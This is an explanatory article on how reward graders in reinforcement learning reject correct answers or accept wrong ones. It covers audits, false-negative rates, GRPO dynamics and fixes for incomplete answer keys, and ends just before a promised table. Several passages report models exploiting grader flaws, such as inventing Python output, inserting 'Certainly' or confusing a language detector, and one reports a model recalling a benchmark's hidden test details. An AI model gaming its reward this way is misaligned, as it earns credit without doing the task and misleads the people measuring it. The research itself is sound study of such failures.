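*Answering Open-Domain Multi-Answer Questions via a Recall-then-Verify Framework* (2021) examined 25 answers that had been counted as wrong and found that 13 were rewordings of an answer in the key and seven were valid answers missing from it. The questions came from AmbigQA, whose keys list several answers to ambiguous questions. The sample is tiny, but it shows that even these keys can omit valid answers.

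### From a sample to a rate

Suppose the grader rejects 4,000 of the policy's 10,000 responses. Reviewers judge 200 of the rejected responses and find 38 (19%) correct. The 95% confidence interval is about 14% to 25%, using Wilson's method, which suits small samples. Halving its width would take roughly four times as many judgments.

If 19% of all 4,000 rejected responses are correct, the grader rejected about 760 correct responses. To get the false-negative rate, the builder also has to count the correct responses that the grader accepted. If all 6,000 accepted responses are correct, the rate is

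760 / (6,000 + 760) ≈ 11.2%

with an interval of about 9% to 14%.

Some accepted responses may be wrong. If reviewers judge 200 of them and find 10 wrong, about 300 of the 6,000 are wrong and 5,700 are correct. The false-negative rate becomes 760 / (5,700 + 760), or about 11.8%. Even if a fifth of the accepted responses were wrong, the rate would rise only to 13.7%.

False positives also matter, and an audit of rejected responses can't find them. *VisualNeedle* (2026), a test of finding small details in crowded images, had people check 1,800 automatic verdicts. Only 3 of the 949 rejected responses were correct, but 61 of the 851 accepted ones were wrong.

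The 19% and the 11% describe the same grader, so it matters what a published percentage is a share of. The 38.5% in *TinyV* (2025) is the share of rejected responses that two language models, not people, judged correct. The 16.4% that Gupta and Joshi cite from Zhu and Kang is the share of supposedly wrong answers that proved correct. The 27.6% that Zhang and colleagues found in MuSiQue is a share of questions, so none of these three figures is a false-negative rate.

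### Rates by topic

An overall rate can hide large differences between topics. The table divides the same invented responses into three subjects.

| Topic | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected responses judged | Judged correct | Estimated correct responses rejected | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 2 | 40 | 1% |
| History | 2,000 | 1,500 | 75 | 9 | 180 | 8% |
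| Biology | 1,000 | 1,500 | 75 | 27 | 540 | 35% |
| All | 6,000 | 4,000 | 200 | 38 | 760 | 11% |

The samples are small, but the difference between arithmetic and biology is too large to be due to chance. The share of rejected responses that are correct has an interval of about 1% to 13% in arithmetic and 26% to 47% in biology. This builder should work on the biology keys first.

Real datasets can differ as much. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) used a language model to recheck answers that official graders had marked wrong on four datasets of questions about images. The share that the model found acceptable varied with the system that wrote the answers, from 28 to 48% on ST-VQA but only from 0 to 4% on ChartQA-Machine.

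Whether a checker accepts a correct answer can depend as much on the answer's form as on its subject. Ma and colleagues took 50,000 answers that the language model Gemini had judged correct and found that a rule-based checker accepted only 22.2% of them on average. It rejected the largest share when the answers were lists or free text. A trained checker helped more in physics and engineering than in economics, where more of the answers were multiple choice.

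### Rewriting the reference answer

A builder can also find false negatives without reviewers by rewriting a reference answer in a way that can't change its meaning, such as turning 1/2 into 2/4 or adding a period, and submitting it to the checker. Each rewritten answer that the checker rejects is a false negative.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, applied 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 reference answers, mostly from mathematics datasets. Some rewrites deliberately changed the meaning, to test for false positives. The audit collected 307,420 verdicts from four checker configurations, two of which were Math-Verify with different settings.

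| Configuration | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Main reason for failures |
|---|---|---|
| String normalizer used with DeepSeekMath | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation |
| String, then numerical, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | The program returned no verdict |
| Math-Verify, default settings | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation |

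Under the default settings, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of Math-Verify's failures. Adding a period to a fraction could make Math-Verify reject the answer. A builder can fix this in minutes by removing stray punctuation before comparing answers.

The configuration that compares answers in three steps never rejected an equivalent rewrite when it returned a verdict. But it accepted every whole-number answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, because it allowed a relative error of 0.01%.

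The percentages are not exactly comparable because Xin scored each configuration only on the kinds of rewrite it was meant to handle. About 2,000 of the reference answers were synthetic. Without them, acceptance ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%.

The measured failure rate could be higher than the rate for real responses. Xin calls it a lower bound because models also write answers that differ from the reference in other ways, but a policy may rarely produce the forms that the checker rejects. For example, a checker that rejects answers ending with a period doesn't affect a policy that never ends an answer with one. The method is best for finding faults in a checker, and measuring how often those faults matter still requires a sample of real responses.

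Rewriting the reference answer can't reveal that the key omits a different valid answer, because every test response keeps the reference's meaning. Rewording "platypus", for example, never produces "echidna". The method also can't detect a wrong key. If the key incorrectly lists "anteater", a reworded "anteater" would still match it.

A builder can partly fill this gap with questions whose correct answers are all known. If a question asks for one of the three main types of rock, the builder can store only "igneous" in the key and submit "sedimentary". A checker that tests for equivalence will always reject that answer, so this test is mainly useful for a judge that may use its own knowledge. The test doesn't measure how many valid answers are missing from other keys.

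### When the key or the test is at fault

Experts can write wrong keys too. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics from specialists. They asked for numerical answers that were hard to guess, which also avoided most notation issues. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to get several problems wrong, but when the researchers consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. After the corrections, the model had answered 49 of the 50 correctly.

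The researchers also found two questions that did not specify a convention, so more than one number was defensible. They extended the key to cover the conventions the tested models had used, but another model might use a different one and still be marked wrong. Rechecking only rejected answers can also miss a mistake that the model and the expert share, though they are unlikely to match by chance when the answer is hard to guess.

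*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined the same problem on a larger scale. Physics PhD students reviewed 250 questions, drawn from four benchmarks, on which the graders had rejected the answers of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Sol.

| Benchmark | Questions reviewed | Question or reference at fault | Grader at fault | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
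| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |

The model was clearly wrong on only 12 of the 250 questions. A better checker would help most on PHYBench, where the grader rejected P/(3√6) even though it equals the reference answer, √6P/18. It would help little on HLE-Physics, where most of the faults were in the questions or references. One PRISM-Physics question asked how long an electron took to reach a detector but gave no distance or speed. The model answered that there was not enough information, but the key listed 33 nanoseconds.

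The faulty questions include ambiguous ones, so these figures don't mean that 95% of the rejected answers were correct. The reviewers saw the reference and an AI-written review before deciding. When two of them reviewed the same question, they agreed 71% of the time, and most of their disagreements were about whether the fault lay with the grader or with the question and its reference.

Tests of code can also reject valid answers. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, a model reads a report of a software problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked the faults the engineers reported.

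The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of all the tasks, the tests required details that the task didn't specify. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description left out, and 5.1% had other faults. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a programmer who fixed the problem with a differently named function would fail.

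The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model had struggled with. But it amounts to 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the 500 are faulty. All of them had passed an earlier review in which three experts checked each task for this kind of fault.

The audit also found a model that could pass a faulty test by recalling the key's source. One task's tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter in its reasoning and recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced it. The model was clearly predicting the key, but it probably learned the name from public text rather than from rewards.

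OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, to developers but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, while engineers who first formed their own judgments found 249. Some tasks had the opposite fault from those described above, with tests that let incomplete fixes pass.

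### Why one audit is not enough

Errors cluster by question. If a grader rejects "echidna" once, it will probably reject it every time, so eight responses to one question reveal less than single responses to eight questions. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured this in 24,998 groups of eight responses to mathematics questions and found a correlation of 0.53 between errors in the same group. With m responses per question and a correlation of ρ, the number of independent responses that would be equally informative is

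m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 1.7

The correlation was close to zero for answers with units but 0.69 for answers with square roots. Xin warns that some of the correlation may reflect differences in how hard the questions are.

If the 200 responses in the earlier audit had come from only 25 questions, with eight responses each, the same correlation would make them about as informative as 42 independent responses. The interval around 19% would widen from 14–25% to about 10–33%. Spreading the sample over many questions avoids most of this loss of precision.

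The share of rejected responses that are correct also rises as the policy improves. Suppose a grader always rejects 10% of correct responses and never accepts a wrong one. If the policy is right half the time, about 9% of the rejected responses are correct. If it is right 95% of the time, about 66% are, with the same grader. This helps explain why so many of the strong models' apparent mistakes in physics turned out to be faults in the benchmark.

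The false-negative rate can also rise. Huang and colleagues found that it did when rule-based checkers graded stronger models. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that worked without reference answers and rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest. They recommend measuring error rates on the policy's own responses at both the start and the end of training.

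The false-negative rate can fall by the end of training because the policy has stopped giving correct answers that the key rejects. In the first group of eight responses about egg-laying mammals, the rate was 43%. If the trained policy answers "platypus" all eight times, the rate falls to zero, although the key is as incomplete as before. A builder should therefore keep the valid answers found in the first audit and check whether the policy still gives them.

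## How rejected correct answers change training

Two graders with the same false-negative rate can affect training very differently. Suppose one grader rejects 40% of correct responses at random. Another accepts the correct answer "platypus" but always rejects "echidna", which is also correct and makes up 40% of the policy's correct responses. The policy can't learn to avoid the first grader's false negatives because they are random, but it can avoid all of the second grader's by never answering "echidna".

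*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* calls the coin's errors *random* and the rejection of every echidna *systematic*. An error is random if its chance depends only on whether the response is correct. It is systematic if its chance also depends on some other feature of the question or response, such as the language, a keyword or the answer itself. Random errors keep the same rate throughout training, but the rate of systematic errors can change because the policy can learn to avoid whatever gets correct responses rejected, or to produce whatever gets wrong ones accepted.

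An incomplete answer key produces systematic errors in the reward. What the policy learns from them carries over to new questions only if the key's writers follow a pattern, such as listing only the most famous animal.

### Random errors and the speed of learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, summarize a grader's random errors in one number:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

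The true-positive rate is the share of correct responses that the grader accepts, which is 1 minus the false-negative rate. J is this rate minus the share of wrong responses that the grader accepts. With rewards of 1 and 0, J is also the difference in expected reward between a correct response and a wrong one. A grader that accepts 70% of correct responses and 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.5.

In the simplest case, with one correct answer and one wrong answer, Rad and colleagues derive how GRPO changes the probability p of the wrong answer:

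dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Here t is training time, η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, p always falls and eventually approaches 0, however noisy the grader is. If J is 0, training has no overall direction. If J is negative, wrong answers earn more than correct ones and the model gets worse. If J is 0.5, the policy needs roughly twice as many steps to reach the same accuracy as it would with a perfect grader.

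False negatives slow training most near the end, when nearly all responses are correct. If the grader never rejects a correct response, the probability p of a wrong response eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, but a constant rate of false negatives slows this to 1/t. At this stage, an accurate grader gives nearly all responses the same reward, so a rare wrong response stands out, but random rejections of correct responses make the wrong one harder to distinguish.

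Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs. As predicted, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But a delay still lowers the final score when training stops after a fixed number of steps. Gupta and Joshi report that the model scored 20.8 with clean rewards and 14.6 to 16.0 with J at 0.3. They add that the gap can persist no matter how long training lasts if the algorithm also penalizes drift from the starting model.

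J can mislead when errors are systematic, because it averages over answers that earn different rewards. In the berry example, writers store "strawberry" with probability 0.4 and the three correct berries with an average probability of 0.2. If the policy gives the three berries equally often and its only wrong answer is "strawberry", J is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. Suppose instead that only a quarter of its wrong answers are "strawberry" and that writers never store the others. The false-positive rate falls to 0.1 and J rises to +0.1, which suggests that the policy will learn correct answers, even though "strawberry" still has a higher expected reward than any of them.

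### Competition among correct answers

The same analysis predicts that a policy can narrow even under a perfect grader. Rad and colleagues sort responses into recurring types, such as different ways of solving a problem, and track y_i, the share of correct responses that are of type i. When J is positive, y_i grows if it is larger than the sum of all the squared shares and shrinks if it is smaller. That sum is the chance that two randomly chosen correct responses are of the same type.

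Suppose the policy answers "platypus" 50% of the time and "echidna" 35% of the time. Their shares of the correct responses are 59% and 41%, and the squares of those shares add up to 0.52. "Platypus" is above that threshold and "echidna" is below it, so "platypus" gains on "echidna" even though both earn a reward of 1. This happens because each rewarded response makes its own answer more likely, and the policy samples "platypus" more often. In the long run, the correct answer that started out most likely ends up with all the probability.

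A policy can lose variety even when the answer key is complete, but the key affects which answer it ends up giving. If the key lists both "echidna" and "platypus", the policy settles on the one it already preferred. If it preferred "platypus" and the key lists only "echidna", "platypus" earns no reward and the policy should switch. When a policy's answers narrow after training on one-answer keys, comparing it with a policy trained on complete keys would help show whether the keys are responsible.

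The prediction also depends on the form of the update. Rad and colleagues derive another version that penalizes each step for moving away from the current policy. In that version, the probabilities of equally rewarded answers grow at the same relative rate, so neither answer displaces the other. Their model also gives each type of response its own adjustable score, whereas a real network shares many parameters across its answers.

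### Teaching arithmetic with a faulty grader

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* tested systematic grading errors on a task that a program can grade perfectly. The models had to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 = 79.637. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps, with 64 new questions per step and four responses to each. They first used an accurate grader, then repeated the training with different faults in the grader. An accurate grader also ran in the background to track the models' true accuracy.

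The table shows how often each trained model was right on 500 new questions. The format faults involve a code that opens a displayed formula in LaTeX, a typesetting system.

| Fault in the grader | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Randomly rejects half of correct responses | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Randomly accepts half of wrong responses | 82.2% | 87.4% |
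| Rejects correct responses that contain the formula code | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct responses that lack the formula code | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

When the grader rejected correct responses containing the formula code, the models learned to avoid the code and then improved almost as much as usual. The paper calls this a delay, which fits Qwen's results under both format faults. But OLMo finished nine points lower when the grader required the code, so the delay evidently lasted beyond the end of that run.

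The researchers also tried a grader that rejected every response in English, which at first included nearly all correct responses. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the program that identified the language. Both models then improved at arithmetic, but later than they did under the other grader faults.

In each of these cases, the model learned the form that the grader accepted and kept the right answer, because a wrong sum received no reward in any language. OLMo's behavior shows that a policy can exploit a flaw in its grader while still giving correct answers. It does not show that OLMo had any representation of a grader, since random variation in its responses could have produced the first rewarded examples.

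The results were far worse when wrong answers earned a reward. Under the "python" fault, the models learned to write something like a Python program and invent its output, although they could have inserted the word and still worked out the sum. In one example, the answer given for the sum above was about −33 instead of 79.637. Under the "Certainly" fault, the models mostly added the word to a sensible calculation, but they stopped improving early because nearly every response already earned a reward.

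To explain the difference, the researchers measured whether responses containing a phrase were more or less accurate than other responses to the same question. They trained OLMo 51 times, each time rewarding any response that contained a particular three-token phrase. Rewarding common phrases that tended to appear in less accurate responses caused collapse. For example, rewarding "reason step by" taught the model to repeat its instructions endlessly, and its accuracy fell to 2%. Rewarding "to the result", which tended to appear in correct calculations, left accuracy at 68%.

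A grader that tolerated errors in only one direction, accepting answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low but not both, made fewer mistakes at first than one that accepted both, but it did more damage. The researchers suggest that a one-sided tolerance steadily pushes the model towards overestimates or underestimates. How consistently the grader made an error also mattered. When "python" earned an undeserved reward only half the time, the models didn't learn to exploit it, and training was nearly normal.

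Real graders can reject correct answers and reward wrong ones at the same time. Adding the format fault to the faults that rewarded wrong answers made little difference, so the false positives largely determined the outcome. Another combination rejected English and rewarded "Certainly". When the grader rejected responses that met both conditions, OLMo's accuracy collapsed, while Qwen was only delayed, because it answered in Chinese and was unlikely to write "Certainly".

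Using the accurate grader at every tenth step was enough to make the plateaus temporary, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the rewarded phrase and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. A builder who checks a sample of responses by hand could therefore find that accuracy has recovered but the model still produces the phrase.

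The main results were similar across three repeated runs and in a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo. But the task is artificial, and the faults were simple enough to state in one line.

The results for rejected formats apply only partly to missing answers. A model can translate "79.637 is the answer" into Chinese without changing its meaning, but switching from "echidna" to "platypus" changes the answer. A model that knows both animals can switch and still be right, while one that knows only echidnas never earns a reward and learns nothing from the question. The paper makes a similar point about a grader that rejects every response in a subject, where training can at best leave the model's ability in that subject unchanged.

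### Errors in real training data

*TinyV*, the source of the earlier finding that 38.5% of rejected responses were correct, also measured how much rejecting correct responses harms training. The researchers first checked 200 of the responses that both model judges had called correct, and found that the judges were wrong about one.

They then trained models on 5,000 hard mathematics questions, with eight responses to each question per pass. By the end of 12 passes, the rule-based checker had rejected at least one correct response to 47% of the questions for one model and 51% for the other. The effect was greatest early in training, when the checker found no correct response to 50% of the questions, while judges based on language models found none for only 35%. On the 15% of questions that made up the difference, the policy had given a correct response, but GRPO had nothing to learn from because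 the checker had rejected all eight responses.

The remedy was a small trained model that rechecks the answers the rule rejects. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B after training with each reward.

| Test | Rule alone | Rule, then small model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.64% | 68.68% | +10.04 |
| MATH | 72.40% | 73.40% | +1.00 |
| AMC | 44.58% | 43.37% | −1.21 |
| Olympiad | 31.65% | 32.40% | +0.75 |
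| Average | 51.82% | 54.46% | +2.64 |

Nearly all the gain came from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions the researchers chose because rules often misjudge their answers. The average gain on the other three tests was only 0.2 points, but the researchers graded those tests with the same rule they used to train the first model, which may have hidden some of the second model's improvement. The training questions were also ones on which the rule had already rejected correct responses, so the gain should be smaller with ordinary training data. The safest conclusion is that false negatives do the most harm on the kinds of questions where they are common.

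Researchers trained a model on answer keys that were supposedly all wrong, and its score on a standard mathematics test came within 5% of the score after training on clean keys. They had made the wrong keys by collecting a model's own answers that didn't match the original keys. Zhu and Kang (2026) later checked 20 of these answers in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and found that eight were right.

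They then used GPT-5 Pro to list every correct answer to each question, and used a program and a second model to check the supposedly wrong answers against those lists. Of these answers, 16.4% were right and had to be removed, partly because the original keys left out valid answers, which GPT-5 Pro found for 9.0% of the dataset. The incomplete keys had therefore made training on wrong keys look less harmful than it was.

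When only truly wrong answer keys were left in the training data, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than it did after clean training, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The drop in score was smaller when fewer keys were wrong, averaging 1.5 points across five tests with 10% wrong keys and 9.8 points with 100%.

The policy also earned 149% more reward on the wrong keys than on the clean keys, because the wrong keys were mistakes it already tended to make. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop", in which training rewards the policy for its existing errors and it explores less. The berry example works the same way if the policy and the people who write its keys both classify strawberries as berries.

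Errors made by people also harmed training. Zhu and Kang took 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset of questions that models must turn into database queries, and found faults in 372. They corrected these by hand and trained five models on each version of the set. The models trained on the original version scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower on a separately corrected test. This is good evidence that faulty keys matter outside artificial experiments, but lower accuracy alone can't show whether the models had learned the annotators' habits or had learned less.

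Changing the algorithm did not solve the problem. Zhu and Kang tried five variants of GRPO on mathematics data in which 50% of the answer keys were wrong, including one designed to correct for known error rates. Even with the true rates, that variant did not reliably beat ordinary GRPO. The correction assumes that errors occur independently of the question, which is not true of errors in an answer key.

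### Which error costs more

Studies of random errors disagree about whether false negatives or false positives do more harm. In Rad and colleagues' coding experiments, false positives were slightly worse. With J at 0.3, the model scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* that false negatives do more harm. They trained two small Qwen models on grade-school mathematics and randomly reversed rewards for individual responses, varying each error rate from 0 to 50%.

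Their own formulas don't clearly support that conclusion. For the larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, they summarize the final accuracy as

0.508 + 0.565f + 0.577n − 0.936f² − 1.978fn − 1.052n² + 0.0344 log₂ r

where f is the false-positive rate, n is the false-negative rate and r is the number of responses per question. Swapping f and n barely changes the result. The terms for errors are close to 0.57(f + n) − (f + n)², so the predicted accuracy depends almost entirely on f + n. Since f + n equals 1 − J, this is roughly what Rad and colleagues' theory would lead one to expect. For the smaller model, with 0.5 billion parameters, the corresponding formula makes false positives the more costly error. A 50% rate lowers the predicted accuracy by 14 points if the errors are all false positives and by 10 points if they are all false negatives.

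The formulas are only rough guides, because Mitsuhashi and colleagues ran each setting once. The formula for the larger model implausibly predicts that a 30% rate of either error alone would raise accuracy by about eight points compared with a perfect grader. The experiment gives better evidence on whether extra computing can make up for a noisy grader. More responses per question usually helped, but with diminishing returns. The larger model did better with 64 responses and 30% of rewards reversed than with four responses and a perfect grader.

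In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on short programming problems. Gupta and Joshi cite the paper as advising builders to prioritize precision (avoiding false positives). Plesner et al. write in the revised paper that their experiment can't settle whether precision should come first, because of how they added the errors.

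They made one random decision about false negatives and another about false positives for each group of responses. Suppose all the responses in a group pass or fail outright. If only the false-negative error occurs, every response scores 0. If only the false-positive error occurs, every response scores 1. GRPO learns nothing in either case. If both occur, the rewards are reversed. With a false-negative rate of a and a false-positive rate of b, the probabilities are:

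| Effect on the group | Probability |
|---|---|
| Rewards stay correct | (1 − a)(1 − b) |
| Rewards are reversed | ab |
| All rewards are the same | a + b − 2ab |

Swapping the false negative and false positive rates changes none of these probabilities. The model's best score was 0.896 with 50% false negatives and 5% false positives, and 0.878 with the rates swapped. This is weak evidence that false positives are worse, because each result comes from a single run and the design gives no reason to expect a difference.

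Grouping the errors also made them less harmful. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the rewards of whole groups 10% of the time, the best score averaged 0.891, compared with 0.900 without errors. Reversing the rewards of 10% of individual responses lowered the average to 0.864. A fully reversed group trains the policy in the wrong direction, but the rewards in the other groups still rank responses correctly, whereas individual reversals distort the ranking within many groups.

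The policy's accuracy may explain much of the remaining disagreement. If 20 of 100 responses are correct, a 20% false-negative rate produces four errors and a 20% false-positive rate produces 16. If 80 are correct, the same rates produce 16 false negatives and four false positives. Rad and colleagues' formula also implies that the effect of each error type depends on accuracy. A grader that rejects 60% of correct responses and accepts 10% of wrong ones has the same J, 0.3, as a grader that rejects 10% of correct responses and accepts 60% of wrong ones. The formula predicts about 30% faster learning under the first grader when the policy is right 20% of the time, and under the second when it is right 80% of the time.

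This fits several of the results. False positives did more harm in Rad and colleagues' experiments, where even clean training reached only 20.8, and for the weaker of Mitsuhashi and colleagues' two models. False negatives did more harm for OLMo in the arithmetic experiment, where it was correct over 90% of the time after training with an accurate grader. Qwen is a partial exception. It also became accurate at arithmetic, but false positives hurt it slightly more.

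All these comparisons use random errors, which the policy can't learn to exploit. When errors are exploitable, false positives are clearly worse than false negatives, as the "python" fault showed. Plesner and colleagues may have seen a milder case when they used language models as graders. Two judges each accepted over 90% of correct programs, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones. The policy trained with the smaller judge peaked at 0.704 and then declined while that judge's scores kept rising. The policy trained with the larger judge reached 0.871. The judges also differed in other ways, and only one policy was trained with each.

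A builder can reasonably tolerate some random false positives and false negatives, but should look first for wrong answers that the grader consistently accepts. Fixing false negatives matters more as the policy improves.

### Incomplete keys and wrong keys

An incomplete key never rewards a wrong answer if all its entries are correct and the checker accepts only matches. A key with a wrong entry can reward a wrong answer and also reject correct ones. Suppose a policy gives ten answers to the egg-laying question: four "platypus", three "echidna", one "anteater" and two "kangaroo". The table shows how four keys would grade them.

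| Key | Correct responses accepted | Wrong responses accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| "platypus" and "echidna" | 7 of 7 | 0 of 3 | 1.00 |
| "platypus" | 4 of 7 | 0 of 3 | 0.57 |
| "platypus" and "anteater" | 4 of 7 | 1 of 3 | 0.24 |
| "anteater" | 0 of 7 | 1 of 3 | −0.33 |

If the key is incomplete but contains only true answers, J equals the true-positive rate, so it can't be negative. It is 0 only when the policy never gives an answer in the key, and then the question has no effect on training. Training with such a key can narrow the policy's answers but can't reward a false one. If the key lists only "anteater", J is negative and the only rewarded answer is false. If it lists both "platypus" and "anteater", J is positive, but both answers earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor the true one.

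A wrong key also has no effect if the policy never gives the stored answer. Keys that repeat the policy's mistakes are more dangerous because the policy will find the reward quickly. This happened in Zhu and Kang's experiment.

However, when they replaced the answers in the key with random ones, such as a random whole number, the model ended up 6.7 to 27.8 points worse than before training. Matches must have been rare, but a lone match in one of their groups of 16 would have had an advantage of about +3.9 and would almost always have been a wrong answer. This may explain the damage. Nothing in that dataset consistently rewarded correct answers, so a few random mistakes in a mostly correct key should do much less harm.

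### What single-answer tasks leave out

Almost all these experiments used questions with one true answer, such as a sum of decimals, which has the same value however a model writes it. The programming problems have many solutions, but their tests are meant to accept any program that behaves correctly, so they work more like a rule than a key that lists one answer. Neither task penalizes a model for choosing one valid answer over another.

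The experiments can therefore show whether training makes a model less accurate, but not whether it makes the model drop valid answers. A policy that always says "platypus" is as accurate as one that alternates between "platypus" and "echidna" when both are correct. Several of the studies also report pass@k, the share of questions that a model gets right at least once in k attempts. This measure can't detect dropped answers either, since 16 repetitions of "platypus" score the same as a mix of the two.

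Zhu and Kang came closest to the missing experiment, which would train models with one-answer keys and with complete keys, then count how many different correct answers each model still gives. They listed all the correct answers to each question, but used the lists to remove correct answers from their wrong keys, and then measured accuracy. The same lists could serve as the complete keys.

The range of models studied is also narrow. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 training studies they reviewed used a Qwen model, and that most of the tasks were mathematical. In the arithmetic experiment, Qwen and OLMo got around the ban on English in different ways, so even the way one model family adapts may not carry over to another.

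## Rewarding more than one correct answer

A builder who finds that a key omits correct answers has five main remedies. From least to most effort, they are to drop or rewrite the question, add answers to the key, reward a set of answers, score responses with a rubric, or judge each answer on evidence. Each one repairs the fault but also gives the policy a new target, because it changes what earns the reward.

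### Dropping or rewriting open questions

Dropping questions with several correct answers, as HuatuoGPT-o1 did, loses almost no data. But in MuSiQue, dropping all such questions, if they could be identified, would remove more than a quarter of the training set.

Rewriting a question so that it has only one correct answer can keep its subject. For example, "Name the egg-laying mammal with a bill like a duck's" has one correct answer, but someone has to find such a detail for every question. Adding answer options is easier to automate, but it trains the policy to pick an answer from a list instead of producing one.

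Choosing from a list of options and answering in one's own words can be quite different skills. In *What Does LALM Post-training Learn?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used about 10,000 multiple-choice questions to train models that answer questions about recordings. With GRPO, one model's score on a standard multiple-choice test rose from 45.2% to 60.0%. When they replaced the recordings with silence, it still gained 11.2 points, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the audio. When they removed the options and asked the model to answer in its own words, the gains largely disappeared. That test compared each answer with a single reference, so it may have rejected some valid answers. Text models may also behave differently, but a builder who adds options should test the trained model without them.

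### Adding answers to the key

When the key lists more than one answer, the simplest reward is 1 for any answer in the key. The policy then maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be in the key.

Someone has to check the answers added to a key. Suppose a builder pools the answers of three independent writers to the berry question. The chance that at least one of them writes "banana" is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, but for "strawberry" it is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%, so the popular mistake is still more likely to be rewarded. If the builder instead adds every true berry to one writer's answer, "banana" always earns 1 and "strawberry" earns an average of 0.4, so the correct answer earns more even if nobody removes the wrong entries.

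Zhang and colleagues automated this process for *A²SEARCH*. They started with 49,938 questions from three datasets: MuSiQue, 2Wiki (which also requires several linked facts) and NQ (real search queries).

| Step | What the pipeline does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Five search models answer each question 16 times | 3.99 million attempts |
| Filtering | A language model and simple rules remove answers that match the reference, duplicates and attempts by models that seem unable to solve the question | 208,829 attempts |
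| Verification | Four judge models decide whether the search results support the answer, and at least three must agree | 19,529 attempts |
| Grouping | A language model merges different wordings of the same answer | Alternative answers for 19.0% of the questions |

The share of questions with an alternative answer was 27.6% in MuSiQue, 19.3% in NQ and 7.2% in 2Wiki. For a question about which country a prince's mother came from, the pipeline added Württemberg, a separate state in her lifetime, to the reference answer "Germany". For a question about where someone died, it added a palace in Constantinople to the reference answer "Constantinople". Many of the additions thus come from vague questions or from answers at different levels of detail, rather than from answers as distinct as the platypus and the echidna.

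The verification was fairly strict. People agreed with the judges on 96 of 100 sampled answers that the judges had accepted. Nobody checked a similar sample of rejected answers, so the 19.0% may be too low.

The pipeline can find only answers that the five search models produce and the judges accept. The evidence came from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which excludes anything that became true later. If none of a model's 16 attempts at a question match the reference, the filter discards them all, because the model seems unable to solve it. That is sensible when the reference is right, but it can also discard correct answers that are missing from the key. For example, if the key contains only "platypus" but "echidna" is also correct, and all five models always answer "echidna", the filter removes every "echidna" and the pipeline can't add it to the key. If the only reference is a wrong answer,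 such as "anteater", the filter discards a model's correct answers unless the model sometimes gives that wrong answer too. On 13.2% of the questions, no attempt matched the reference, so the pipeline couldn't add anything.

### Scoring a list with F1

A longer key doesn't stop a policy from settling on its favorite answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore let a response contain several answers and scored the whole list with *answer-level F1*. This combines precision, the share of the response's answers that are in the key, with recall, the share of the key's answers that are in the response:

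F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 also equals twice the number of matches divided by the total number of answers in the response and the key. A response in the wrong format earns 0, and a correctly formatted one with no matches earns 0.1. Any other response earns 1 − 0.4 × (1 − F1). The table applies these rules to the berry question with the key "banana", "tomato" and "grape".

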